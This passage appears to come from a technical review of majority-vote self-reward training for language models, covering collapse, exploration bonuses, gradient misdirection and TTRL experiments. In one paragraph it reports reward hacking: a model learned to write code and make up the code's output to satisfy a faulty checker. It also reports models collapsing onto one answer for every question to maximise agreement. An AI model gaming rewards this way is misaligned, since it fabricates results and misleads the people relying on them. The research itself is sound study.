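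The choice of reference also matters. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses training that always compares the policy with a fixed copy of the original model. Repeating the exact optimization then gives the same distribution each time, provided the majority doesn't change. In the example, the wrong answer would move to 64% and the right one to 21%, and both would stay there in later rounds. The fixed reference limits the right answer's loss only if β is large enough. With β at 0.1, the first update would already put more than 99.99% of the probability on the wrong answer.

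### When the vote is close

The assumption of a stable majority is weakest when two answers are almost equally likely. In the example, if the other 25% is spread over many answers, a vote over eight samples returns the right answer about 44% of the time, counting half of the ties as correct. With 64 samples, it still does so about a third of the time. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids this problem by proving convergence for the expected reward, averaged over all possible votes, and explicitly excludes the effect of sampling noise.

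Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often noise changes the winner. They first treat each answer as having its own score, or logit, which training can change independently. Suppose the two leading answers start with a small difference in logits, g, and the learning rate is η. The runner-up then wins with approximately the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds

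g / (σ√η)

where σ measures the noise that the votes add along the way. Smaller steps average over more votes before the outcome is settled, so cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the noise relative to the lead. In a simulated question with ten options, two close leaders and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

Noise can equally help a right answer that starts just behind or defeat one that starts just ahead. It matters only briefly, because each time an answer wins, it becomes more likely to win again. Hwang and colleagues considered a question decided once an answer reached 95%. In the sets of questions they continued training on for 300 steps, the answer did not change afterwards on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

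### Keeping other answers alive

If the problem is that probability concentrates on one answer, an obvious remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study how much variety the training must reward. Exploration is their word for any term in the reward or training objective that keeps the policy spread over many answers, and the exploration coefficient is that term's weight.

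They find three regimes, separated by a lower and an upper boundary:

- Below the lower boundary, only collapsed policies are stable.
- Above the upper boundary, only policies spread over many answers are stable.
- Between the boundaries, both can be stable, and the starting policy decides which one results.

The boundaries have an exact formula when an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. The lower boundary is 1/n and the upper one is n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, these are 0.10 and 0.28. Between them, more concentrated policies need more exploration. If one answer has probability M, below one half, and the others share the rest equally, the coefficient must exceed

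n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

to stop the leader from taking over. For ten answers this is 0.18 when the leader has 20%, and 0.27 when it has 40%. Once the leader has half of the probability, only a coefficient above the upper boundary will bring it back down. Preventing collapse is therefore cheapest at the start of training.

The majority-vote reward needs considerably more exploration than the agreement reward, probably because a vote gives the whole reward to the leading answer even when its lead is small. For ten answers and groups of sixteen, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority-vote reward, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward. These values apply to policies with one leading answer and equal probabilities for the rest. The original majority-vote experiments by Zuo and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which is far below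 the lower boundary when the two are roughly compared. In this model, raising the sampling temperature changes how quickly the policy collapses but not whether it does.

### Why the place of a bonus matters

Another way to encourage exploration is to give a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang use a bonus of −c ln p, where p is the answer's share of the group and c is a coefficient. The effect depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

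When a policy is near collapse, seven samples in a group of eight might give the leading answer and one a different answer. The vote gives each of the seven a reward 1 higher than the eighth. The bonus is c · log(8/7) for the common answer and c · log 8 for the rare one, a difference of c · log 7, or about 1.95c, in favour of the rare answer. If the bonus is part of the reward, the rare sample therefore gets the higher total when c exceeds about 0.514. GRPO then divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not which sample has the larger one.

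If the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the division affects only the vote's rewards. Seven ones and a zero have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division raises the lead from 1 to 3.02, and c must exceed 1.554 to overcome it. For a group of G samples near collapse, the threshold for c is 1/log(G − 1) if the bonus is added before the division and G/√(G − 1) times that if it is added after. While the policy is still spread out, a smaller c is enough to prevent collapse, but adding the bonus after the division still requires more than twice the c needed when adding it before.

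| Group size | Before the division | After the division, policy spread out | After the division, policy near collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

The middle column is for questions with free-form answers. The division also doesn't apply to penalties and entropy terms that an implementation adds separately to GRPO's training objective, so their effective strength changes as the policy changes.

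### Why variety cannot correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that if exploration treats all answers alike, no amount of it will let the right answer overtake a wrong one that starts out more probable. To overtake it, the right answer would at some moment need exactly the same probability. Neither the vote nor the exploration term depends on which answer is correct, so the two probabilities would stay equal from then on. The same argument works backwards in time, so they must always have been equal, which contradicts the assumption that the wrong answer started out more probable.

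The proof applies to the expected update on one question and requires that update to vary smoothly with the policy. Under those conditions, exploration could keep the right answer in the 40/35/25 example from disappearing but could never make it the majority. Making it the majority would require a signal that depends on whether an answer is correct, such as the output of a program that checks answers.

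Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 128 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They used gold labels to choose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They trained for 200 steps with groups of eight. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer had at least 95% of the samples, and left out problems that were already close to that threshold before training.

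Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed, depending on the random seed. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2% in all six seeds. With the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed. Tests of other coefficients put the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, in line with the calculations.

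Preventing collapse kept more right answers among the samples. Pass@32 was 71.0% with the bonus before the division and 56.1% without a bonus. But pass@1 was 36.5% with the bonus, hardly above the untrained model's 35.4%, while training without a bonus raised it to 48.1%. The convergence theorem explains the 48.1% well, because the initial majority was right on half of the problems and a model that collapsed onto it everywhere would score 50%.

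The extra right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separately trained model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but the model before training reached 60.3%. On these problems, the bonus limited the damage that training did to the pool of solutions but did not make the pool better than it was before training. The test covers one model and a set of problems chosen to be difficult, on which majority-vote training did not improve the accuracy of the vote.

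### Sharpening as improvement

The rise in pass@1 from 35.4% to 48.1% is still a real gain for someone who wants one answer. An earlier theory explains why a model can make such gains without outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the principle that processing data cannot add information to it. Training a model on its own outputs therefore can't teach it anything it doesn't already contain in some form. But it can make hidden knowledge easier to reach, so that a good answer that used to take many samples to find comes out on the first attempt.

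They call this sharpening. In their definition, the model scores its own responses with a self-reward, such as the probability it gives to the whole response. Training then moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses. A sharpened model gives a top-scoring response at least 1 − δ of the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts, where δ and ε are small.

The improvement is computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can require an impractically long search. Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find it. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 60% but leads to three equally likely responses, and another has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same response. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and returns a response with a probability of 20%, missing the one with 40%. Huang, Block and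 colleagues prove that greedy decoding can't miss a response that has more than half of the total probability, because at every step its next token is more probable than all the alternatives together. Training therefore only has to raise the probability of the most probable response above one half for greedy decoding to find it every time.

The same reasoning applies to votes. If the roles in the earlier example are reversed, the right answer has 40% of the probability and the leading wrong answer has 35%. A single sample is then right 40% of the time, a vote over eight samples about 56% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 samples about 97% of the time. If training moves nearly all the probability to the right answer, one sample becomes as accurate as the vote over 1,000 was before. The search through many samples happens once, during training, instead of each time someone asks the question.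 Researchers call this amortization.

Sharpening needs many samples to bring out knowledge that the starting model almost never expresses. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this requirement with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the best-scoring response. If that response has a probability of 1 in 100, it takes about 100 samples to see it once. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any method of this kind needs grows in proportion to the coefficient.

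The result is better only if the self-reward favours good responses, which the theory leaves to experiment. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding. The theory also concerns the probability of whole responses, while a majority vote adds up the probabilities of all responses with the same final answer. The two can favour different answers if many different solutions lead to the right answer and a single common solution leads to a wrong one.

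### Answers inside a network

The calculations for a single question mostly assume that training can change each answer's logit separately. In a neural network, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one answer also changes others. Hwang and colleagues show that this can determine which of two closely matched answers wins. As training pushes down the less popular answers, it also pushes down whichever of the two leading answers is more closely tied to them through the parameters. The initial runner-up can then win because of the network's structure, even without chance variation in the votes.

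The formula was tested on ten-option questions that models answered with a single letter. When it ignored the links between answers, it matched the results only with a learning rate 12 to 40 times the real value. Simulations of each run that used links measured before training predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The analysis does not cover clipping, penalties, or answers that follow long chains of reasoning.

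Analysing one question at a time also ignores the fact that questions share the model's parameters. If training on one question did not affect the others, and each question kept its initial majority answer, training could raise the accuracy of a single sample to that of a large vote by the starting model, but no higher. But the models that Zuo and colleagues trained surpassed that vote, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

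## Mathematics and measurement: what happens across many questions

Because all questions share a network's parameters, an update on one restaurant-bill question also changes the model's answers to other questions. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) call this semantic coupling in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*. They studied training with gold rewards. A small group of samples often contains only some of the correct ways to answer, and the update can make the missing ones less likely. In their cat-breed illustration, training a model only on Persians lowered its accuracy on Siamese cats, and accuracy fell faster when the two classes were more strongly coupled.

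Two papers from October 2026 reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about what coupling does when the labels come from a majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, find that the errors from wrong labels largely cancel out across questions. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how a small bias shared by many questions can grow until the model gives the same answer to all of them.

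### One update from many questions

A training step usually covers a batch of many questions. Each question contributes a gradient, the parameter change computed from its samples and their advantages, and the batch update is the sum of these gradients. The majority-vote reward and the gold reward produce different batch updates only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong.

Wilson and colleagues found that training on a question has little influence on the model's answers to that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output for that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question.

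A wrong label therefore has only a weak effect on its own question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers looked at 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. They estimate that the majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which helped almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

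### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare the two updates, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

G_mv = (1 − β) · G_gold + E⊥

The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the majority vote fails to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. E⊥ is the misdirection, which moves the parameters somewhere the gold update would not. If R is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of the gold update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

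cos = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The size of R depends on how the errors add up. Suppose B gradients have a typical length s and an average pairwise alignment ρ, which is 0 if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical. The squared length of their sum is B·s²·(1 + (B − 1)ρ). Without alignment, the length of the sum grows only with the square root of B, like the distance covered by someone who takes steps in random directions. With alignment, it grows in proportion to B once B is well above 1/ρ. Applying this to both the errors and the gold gradients gives the formula for misdirection:

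R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and the gold gradients, and ρ_g is the alignment of the gold gradients. The remaining term, ρ_e, is the error alignment, which Wilson and colleagues call coherence. It measures the extent to which wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. Only the part of each error perpendicular to the gold update counts.

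The table shows R for an invented case in which 40% of the majority answers are wrong, the errors and gold gradients have equal length, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | R with unaligned errors | R with errors as aligned as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

A large enough batch makes the misdirection arbitrarily small when errors are unaligned, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. But if the errors are aligned, R never falls below ε·(s_e/s_g)·√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

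### Measuring the direction on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response. A reward only changes the weight each gradient gets, so they could calculate the updates that different rewards would have produced from the same samples.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and measured three cosines: X between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y between the gold updates on the two halves, and Z between the two majority-vote updates. They then estimated the cosine without this noise as

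c = X / √(YZ)

This is Spearman's correction for attenuation, with agreement between halves in place of the reliabilities. Comparing different questions meets its requirement of uncorrelated errors.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
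| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The corrected cosine is 1 within the margin of error for every model, although the intervals for the Llama models include values as low as 0.92. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, which a real cosine cannot exceed.) In Qwen3-4B-Base, the error alignment on questions with a wrong majority was 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. The gold gradients on these questions had an alignment of 0.0066.

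The corrected cosine describes an unlimited batch. In the actual batches from Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the cosine was 0.93 and the misdirection was 0.43 times the length of the gold update. These figures leave out questions on which all samples earned the same gold reward, which made up 92 of the 256 in the first batch. On some of these, no sample was correct, and a majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer. When the researchers included the omitted questions, the corrected cosine was 0.985 and its interval still contained 1, but the misdirection rose to 0.75. The main comparison therefore understates how much a majority vote changes the model in ways that gold labels would not.

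### The same error rate with a different structure

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their alignment, Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. In one, they flipped each reward at random with probability ε, which gives a reward r an expected value of (1 − 2ε)r + ε. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, the update is 60% of its original size. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the same result for unequal error rates, where the factor is 1 minus the sum of two rates: the share of right answers rejected and the share of wrong answers accepted.

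In the other version, they flipped the same share of rewards based on response length. They took the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors favoured short responses on every question.

| Rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

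At a 30% error rate, the update from the length rule points slightly away from the gold update, while the update from random flips still points in the same direction as the gold update. This is the paper's strongest evidence that alignment matters more than the error rate, because nothing else differs between the columns.

The majority vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of responses in this comparison. Even when the majority answer is wrong, most samples often get the right reward, because wrong answers that differ from the majority still earn zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a case in which only 37% of majority answers but 92% of rewards were correct at the start of training.

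Rewards for confidence did less well. They reward the same kind of response on every question, so their errors are more likely to align across questions. After correction for response length, the self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 with gold on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of checker errors over full training runs, rather than the single update that a cosine describes. The models were trained to add decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker that the researchers could corrupt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 85.6% accuracy with correct rewards and 82.2% when the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the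 code's output. OLMo3-7B was more sensitive to random errors. Rejecting a random half of its right answers cut its final accuracy from 93.5% to 80.0%.

Some systematic errors did little harm. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, Qwen learned to avoid the format and still reached 85.2%. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, training mostly slowed, because the model had difficulty producing answers within the required range. The damage depends on whether the model can learn to produce what the faulty reward favours, which is also Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion.

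The error rate still matters. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced gold labels with a model's own wrong answers and trained on them for three passes. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with correct labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. In the formula, a higher ε increases misdirection in any finite batch, and if every label is wrong, no correct labels can outweigh the errors. Fixed labels may also do more damage on repeated passes because the same errors recur.

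*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that training can reinforce a wrong label only if the policy can already produce that answer. A label chosen by majority vote always meets this condition, because at least one sample has just given that answer.

### What happened during training

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with gold rewards and once with majority-vote rewards, using the same 256 questions at each step. At step 20 of the majority-vote run, the update moved the model 98% as far in the gold update's direction as the gold update itself would have, and the angle between the two updates was only 14 degrees.

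They then tested whether the model had improved on questions it did not train on. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), and only 3 of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong. To estimate how often chance alone turns a wrong majority into a right one, the researchers compared two halves of the samples from step 20. A majority answer that was wrong in one half was right in the other in only 4 of 55 cases (7%). At most three of the 134 problems closely resembled training questions, so most of the corrections must have come from what the model learned on other questions.

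The labels had to come from the current policy to work this well. The researchers relabelled the responses from step 20 with the original model's majority answers. These were almost as accurate as the current model's majority answers (right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold part of the update instead of 98%, with slightly more misdirection.

Training with gold rewards still produced better results. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote rewards and to 0.845 with gold rewards. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. Majority-vote training therefore achieved about 90% of the gold run's gain in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64.

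Misdirection from small batches doesn't seem to explain this gap. Doubling the batch to 512 questions should have reduced it, but the difference in maj@64 at step 10 stayed about the same, although the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero. The gap may instead come from small errors that build up over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors in different updates had an average pairwise cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients, so their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unaligned errors would. The results come from a short run of a single model, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what happened after step 15, when the model's outputs began to vary much more.

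### A direction that moves every answer

Peize Ding starts from the possibility that a parameter change moves all answers the same way. In a language model, such a change could produce a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

The mathematical model has N questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on question i are zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. The parameter uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. With three samples per question, the expected push on the log-odds is

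F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of A. This is the single-question update from before, apart from a constant factor.

A batch includes any given question only occasionally, so uᵢ receives about 1/N of the training signal. But every question in every batch acts on v. With a learning rate η, the average change is

rate of change of zᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The first term is local sharpening, which makes each question more certain of its own leading answer. The second is the shared drift, which moves every question in the same direction.

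Suppose half of the questions lean towards A and half lean equally strongly towards B, with log-odds of +a and −a. Their pushes cancel and the shared drift is zero. Now suppose that chance shifts all the log-odds slightly towards A, by an amount w. The average push becomes

⟨F⟩ = ½ · [F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a) · w

where F′ is the slope of F. If the slope is positive, the shift strengthens the questions that already favour A more than it strengthens those that favour B, and the shared drift makes the shift larger still. F rises from zero at even odds to a peak of 0.096, which it reaches when the leading answer has 79% of the probability, and then falls. So a shared shift grows while the questions are undecided and dies away once their leading answers have more than 79%.

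### The critical number of questions

The outcome depends on whether sharpening makes the questions confident before the shift can change their answers. The shift grows at the rate ηλ²·F′(a), while a grows at (η/N)·F(a). Dividing one by the other removes time from the calculation:

change in log w per unit of a = λ²N · F′(a) / F(a)

Adding this up from the starting value of a to the peak gives the total growth of the shift on a logarithmic scale:

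Λ = λ²N · ln[F* / F(a)]

where F* is the peak value, 0.096. The shift ends up e^Λ times as large as it began. Adding questions increases Λ because local sharpening takes longer, which leaves more time for the shift to grow. If chance creates a shift of size δ, the critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F* / F(a)])

Above it, all questions end up with the same answer, and each still earns the full majority-vote reward.

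In simulations with random sampling and real votes, collapse began when Λ was about 2.6. The table compares the number of questions calculated from that value with the number Ding found in the simulations, for λ = 0.1.

| Leading answer's share before training | Calculated critical number | Critical number in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 160 | 189 |
| 62% | 510 | 536 |
| 75% | 10,300 | 8,740 |
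| 80% or more | None | No collapse with up to 16,384 questions |

Initial confidence therefore protects a model, whether or not its leading answers are right. The simulated models began with the correct majority answer on 80% of the questions. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed close to 80%. Above it, the majority-vote reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell to 50%, the same as always choosing A. Doubling λ cut the critical number by a factor of nearly five, while making the batch sixteen times as large only about doubled it.

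Training the model to be surer of A on one question can also make it surer of B on a question where it already prefers B. Ding calls this protective coupling, and it makes the model confident on all questions sooner. When the coupling is strong enough relative to the shared drift, adding more questions never causes a collapse. In simulations where its strength was at least half of λ, no runs collapsed, even with 32,768 questions.

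### A small Transformer

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The model trained briefly on correct labels, then on its own majority votes for 100 passes through the questions. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, but all six did with 512 or more. Making the starting model less certain led to more collapses.

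A second version of the network removed most of the shared direction. It processed each question twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and took the difference between the outputs, which cancels any bias towards one answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias at least as strong as a question's effect on itself, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

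Predictions for individual networks were much less accurate. Ding measured the couplings before training on votes began and used them to simulate each run. The simulations ranked the runs well by risk of collapse, but they predicted collapse in 46% of runs when it happened in 71%. They predicted the more common outcome for 71% of the combinations of network and number of questions, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. For one network, the theory predicted that a shared shift would barely grow, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

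This is partly because the couplings change during training. In one case, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass. But the networks without the swapping step changed less, so this doesn't explain all the errors.

Ding also tried a bonus for keeping A and B equally common across questions. The bonus prevented the collapse onto one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. Another shared direction became dominant, and the network sorted the questions into two groups by a rule unrelated to the task. A model can therefore give varied answers and still fail in this way.

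### Whether the two papers conflict

The two papers cover different amounts of training. In the first 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues used about 5,000 of the 29,000 questions, less than one full pass. Ding's simulations usually made 300 passes. So a majority vote could give nearly the same updates as gold labels in a short run and still lead to collapse in a long one.

Ding's model also predicts low error alignment at the start. While leanings towards A and B are balanced, errors on different questions cancel in their effect on the shared parameter. They begin to align only after a shared shift has grown large enough to make one answer more common among the wrong majorities. Measuring alignment before training therefore cannot show whether a shift will grow later.

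The small alignment between the errors of different steps may be the start of such a shift. If it stayed at 0.030, the accumulated error after nine steps would be only 11% longer than with no alignment, but after 100 steps it would be twice as long and after 1,000 more than five times. That alone wouldn't produce a collapse, because the gold gradients are much better aligned and their sum grows faster. The accumulated error could overtake that sum only if the errors became more aligned during training, as they would in Ding's model. Neither paper tests this in a language model that goes on to collapse, since Ding did not use a pretrained language model and Wilson and colleagues stopped too early.

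Wilson and colleagues and Ding give conflicting practical advice. Wilson and colleagues suggest drawing fresh and varied questions so that errors don't accumulate, whereas Ding suggests training in small chunks because, in his theory, a larger set of questions is a risk. If a model never sees a question twice, the theory implies that the result depends mainly on whether shared drift or protective coupling is stronger. The corrected majority answers on unseen problems suggest that protective coupling was stronger in the short Qwen run. In longer runs, He and colleagues found that training collapsed with large sets of questions but not with small ones, which is the pattern Ding set out to explain.

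### Random and systematic error across questions

Aligned and unaligned errors resemble, respectively, systematic and random errors in test theory. Averaging over more questions removes unaligned errors from the direction of the update but leaves aligned ones. A mistake that most samples repeat on one question can therefore cancel against unrelated mistakes on other questions. In generalizability theory's terms, the direction of the update is the object of measurement and the question is a facet, a condition of measurement that varies.

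The comparison fits aligned errors less well, because a systematic error in a reward does not always misdirect training. It may only make the update smaller or favour something the model cannot learn to produce. When unaligned errors cancel, the labels are still wrong, but the batch has enough other information to outweigh them. It might not have enough on a subject where the model's correct answers share no useful method.

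The comparison fails over time because each training step changes the model that produces the next votes. In Ding's simulations, the shared shift began as chance variation in the samples, and the majority-vote reward turned it into an error that the model repeated on every question.

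## Training experiments with majority-vote rewards

Researchers began publishing full training runs with majority-vote rewards in 2025. The first results were better than expected from the mathematics of a single question, but researchers later reported that training could collapse.

### Training on the test questions

In April 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model trains on a test's questions, without the answers, before taking the test. They applied the majority-vote reward to one benchmark at a time. They trained for 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024, 30 passes through AMC (an easier American competition) and 10 through MATH-500. The table shows single-sample accuracy, in percent, before and after training.

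| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
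| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

All six models improved on the three mathematics benchmarks, but their scores on GPQA changed little. This fits the audits of fixed models, in which agreement was a weaker sign of correctness on GPQA's four-option questions than on AIME.

Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) can rise for several reasons. If training only makes the samples agree, pass@1 can rise to the old maj@k but no higher. If training also turns correct minority answers into majority answers, maj@k rises too. If the model reaches right answers that it practically never gave before, pass@k rises even for large k.

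TTRL made the majority answers more accurate as well as making samples agree more often. Wilson and colleagues, citing data from Zuo and colleagues, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% during training, while its single-sample accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. Agreement with the original majority answers could raise single-sample accuracy only to 66.4%, so it can explain at most about 20 of the 37 points gained, and the rest requires better majority answers.

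He and colleagues made the same comparison with votes over up to 1,024 samples, enough for the untrained model's vote to stop improving. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that vote was right 50.8% of the time, while a single sample from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5B version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. He and colleagues name the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores are the ones Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. Neither group measured pass@k with many samples here, so the correct answers that became the majority after training may already have been among the untrained model's samples. The results are therefore evidence that training made the models better at selecting correct answers, but not that it taught them to produce new ones.

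Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with gold labels, and the accuracy curve was close to the one from majority votes. When they trained on one benchmark, accuracy also rose on the others, so the model had not just memorized its own answers to the training questions.

### Self-rewarded training and its collapse

At about the same time, Shafayat and colleagues studied a similar method, self-rewarded training, training mainly on questions that were not in the test sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and on DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder competition problems. They measured average single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

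On each training set, peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's. On MATH and the old AIME problems, the peak matched that of training with gold labels. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with gold labels eventually achieved, and then fell while the gold-label run kept improving. Shafayat and colleagues report only single-sample accuracy for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more agreement and how much from better selection.

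As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. The model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. It was in effect the hypothetical model that answers "7" to everything, with full agreement and almost no correct answers.

The decline on DAPO began before the model had seen all the questions. Each step used 16, so 600 steps covered at most 9,600 of the 17,398 questions. Repeated errors on the same questions therefore can't have caused the decline, and training on new questions, as Wilson and colleagues recommend, did not prevent it. On MATH, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the dataset.

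Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held back 1% of DAPO with gold labels and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so about 170 labelled questions were enough to avoid the collapse.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took all majority votes from the untrained model and kept them throughout. Training stayed stable and did about as well as with updated votes.
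- **Choosing easier questions.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the untrained model's samples agreed most. Training lasted three passes without collapse and reached about the same accuracy as gold labels on the full set. Selecting questions by the model's actual success rate worked similarly but needs gold labels.

Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's labels delivered only 63% of the gold part of an update at step 20. This can be compatible with the success of fixed labels, because a longer run can make up for smaller updates in the right direction. However, fixing labels isn't always safe. In an extreme test, He and colleagues fixed both the labels and the samples and made 1,024 updates from them. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on new problems fell to zero.

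Shafayat and colleagues also trained directly on test questions, as in TTRL. On AIME 2024, the model's samples soon agreed on nearly every question, so the reward provided no further training signal. Accuracy stayed high. The accuracy of the majority answer among 32 samples (maj@32) improved only modestly over the untrained model, with larger gains on larger test sets. Much of the benefit on small test sets therefore came from the model agreeing with itself more often.

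### How close the reward comes to gold labels

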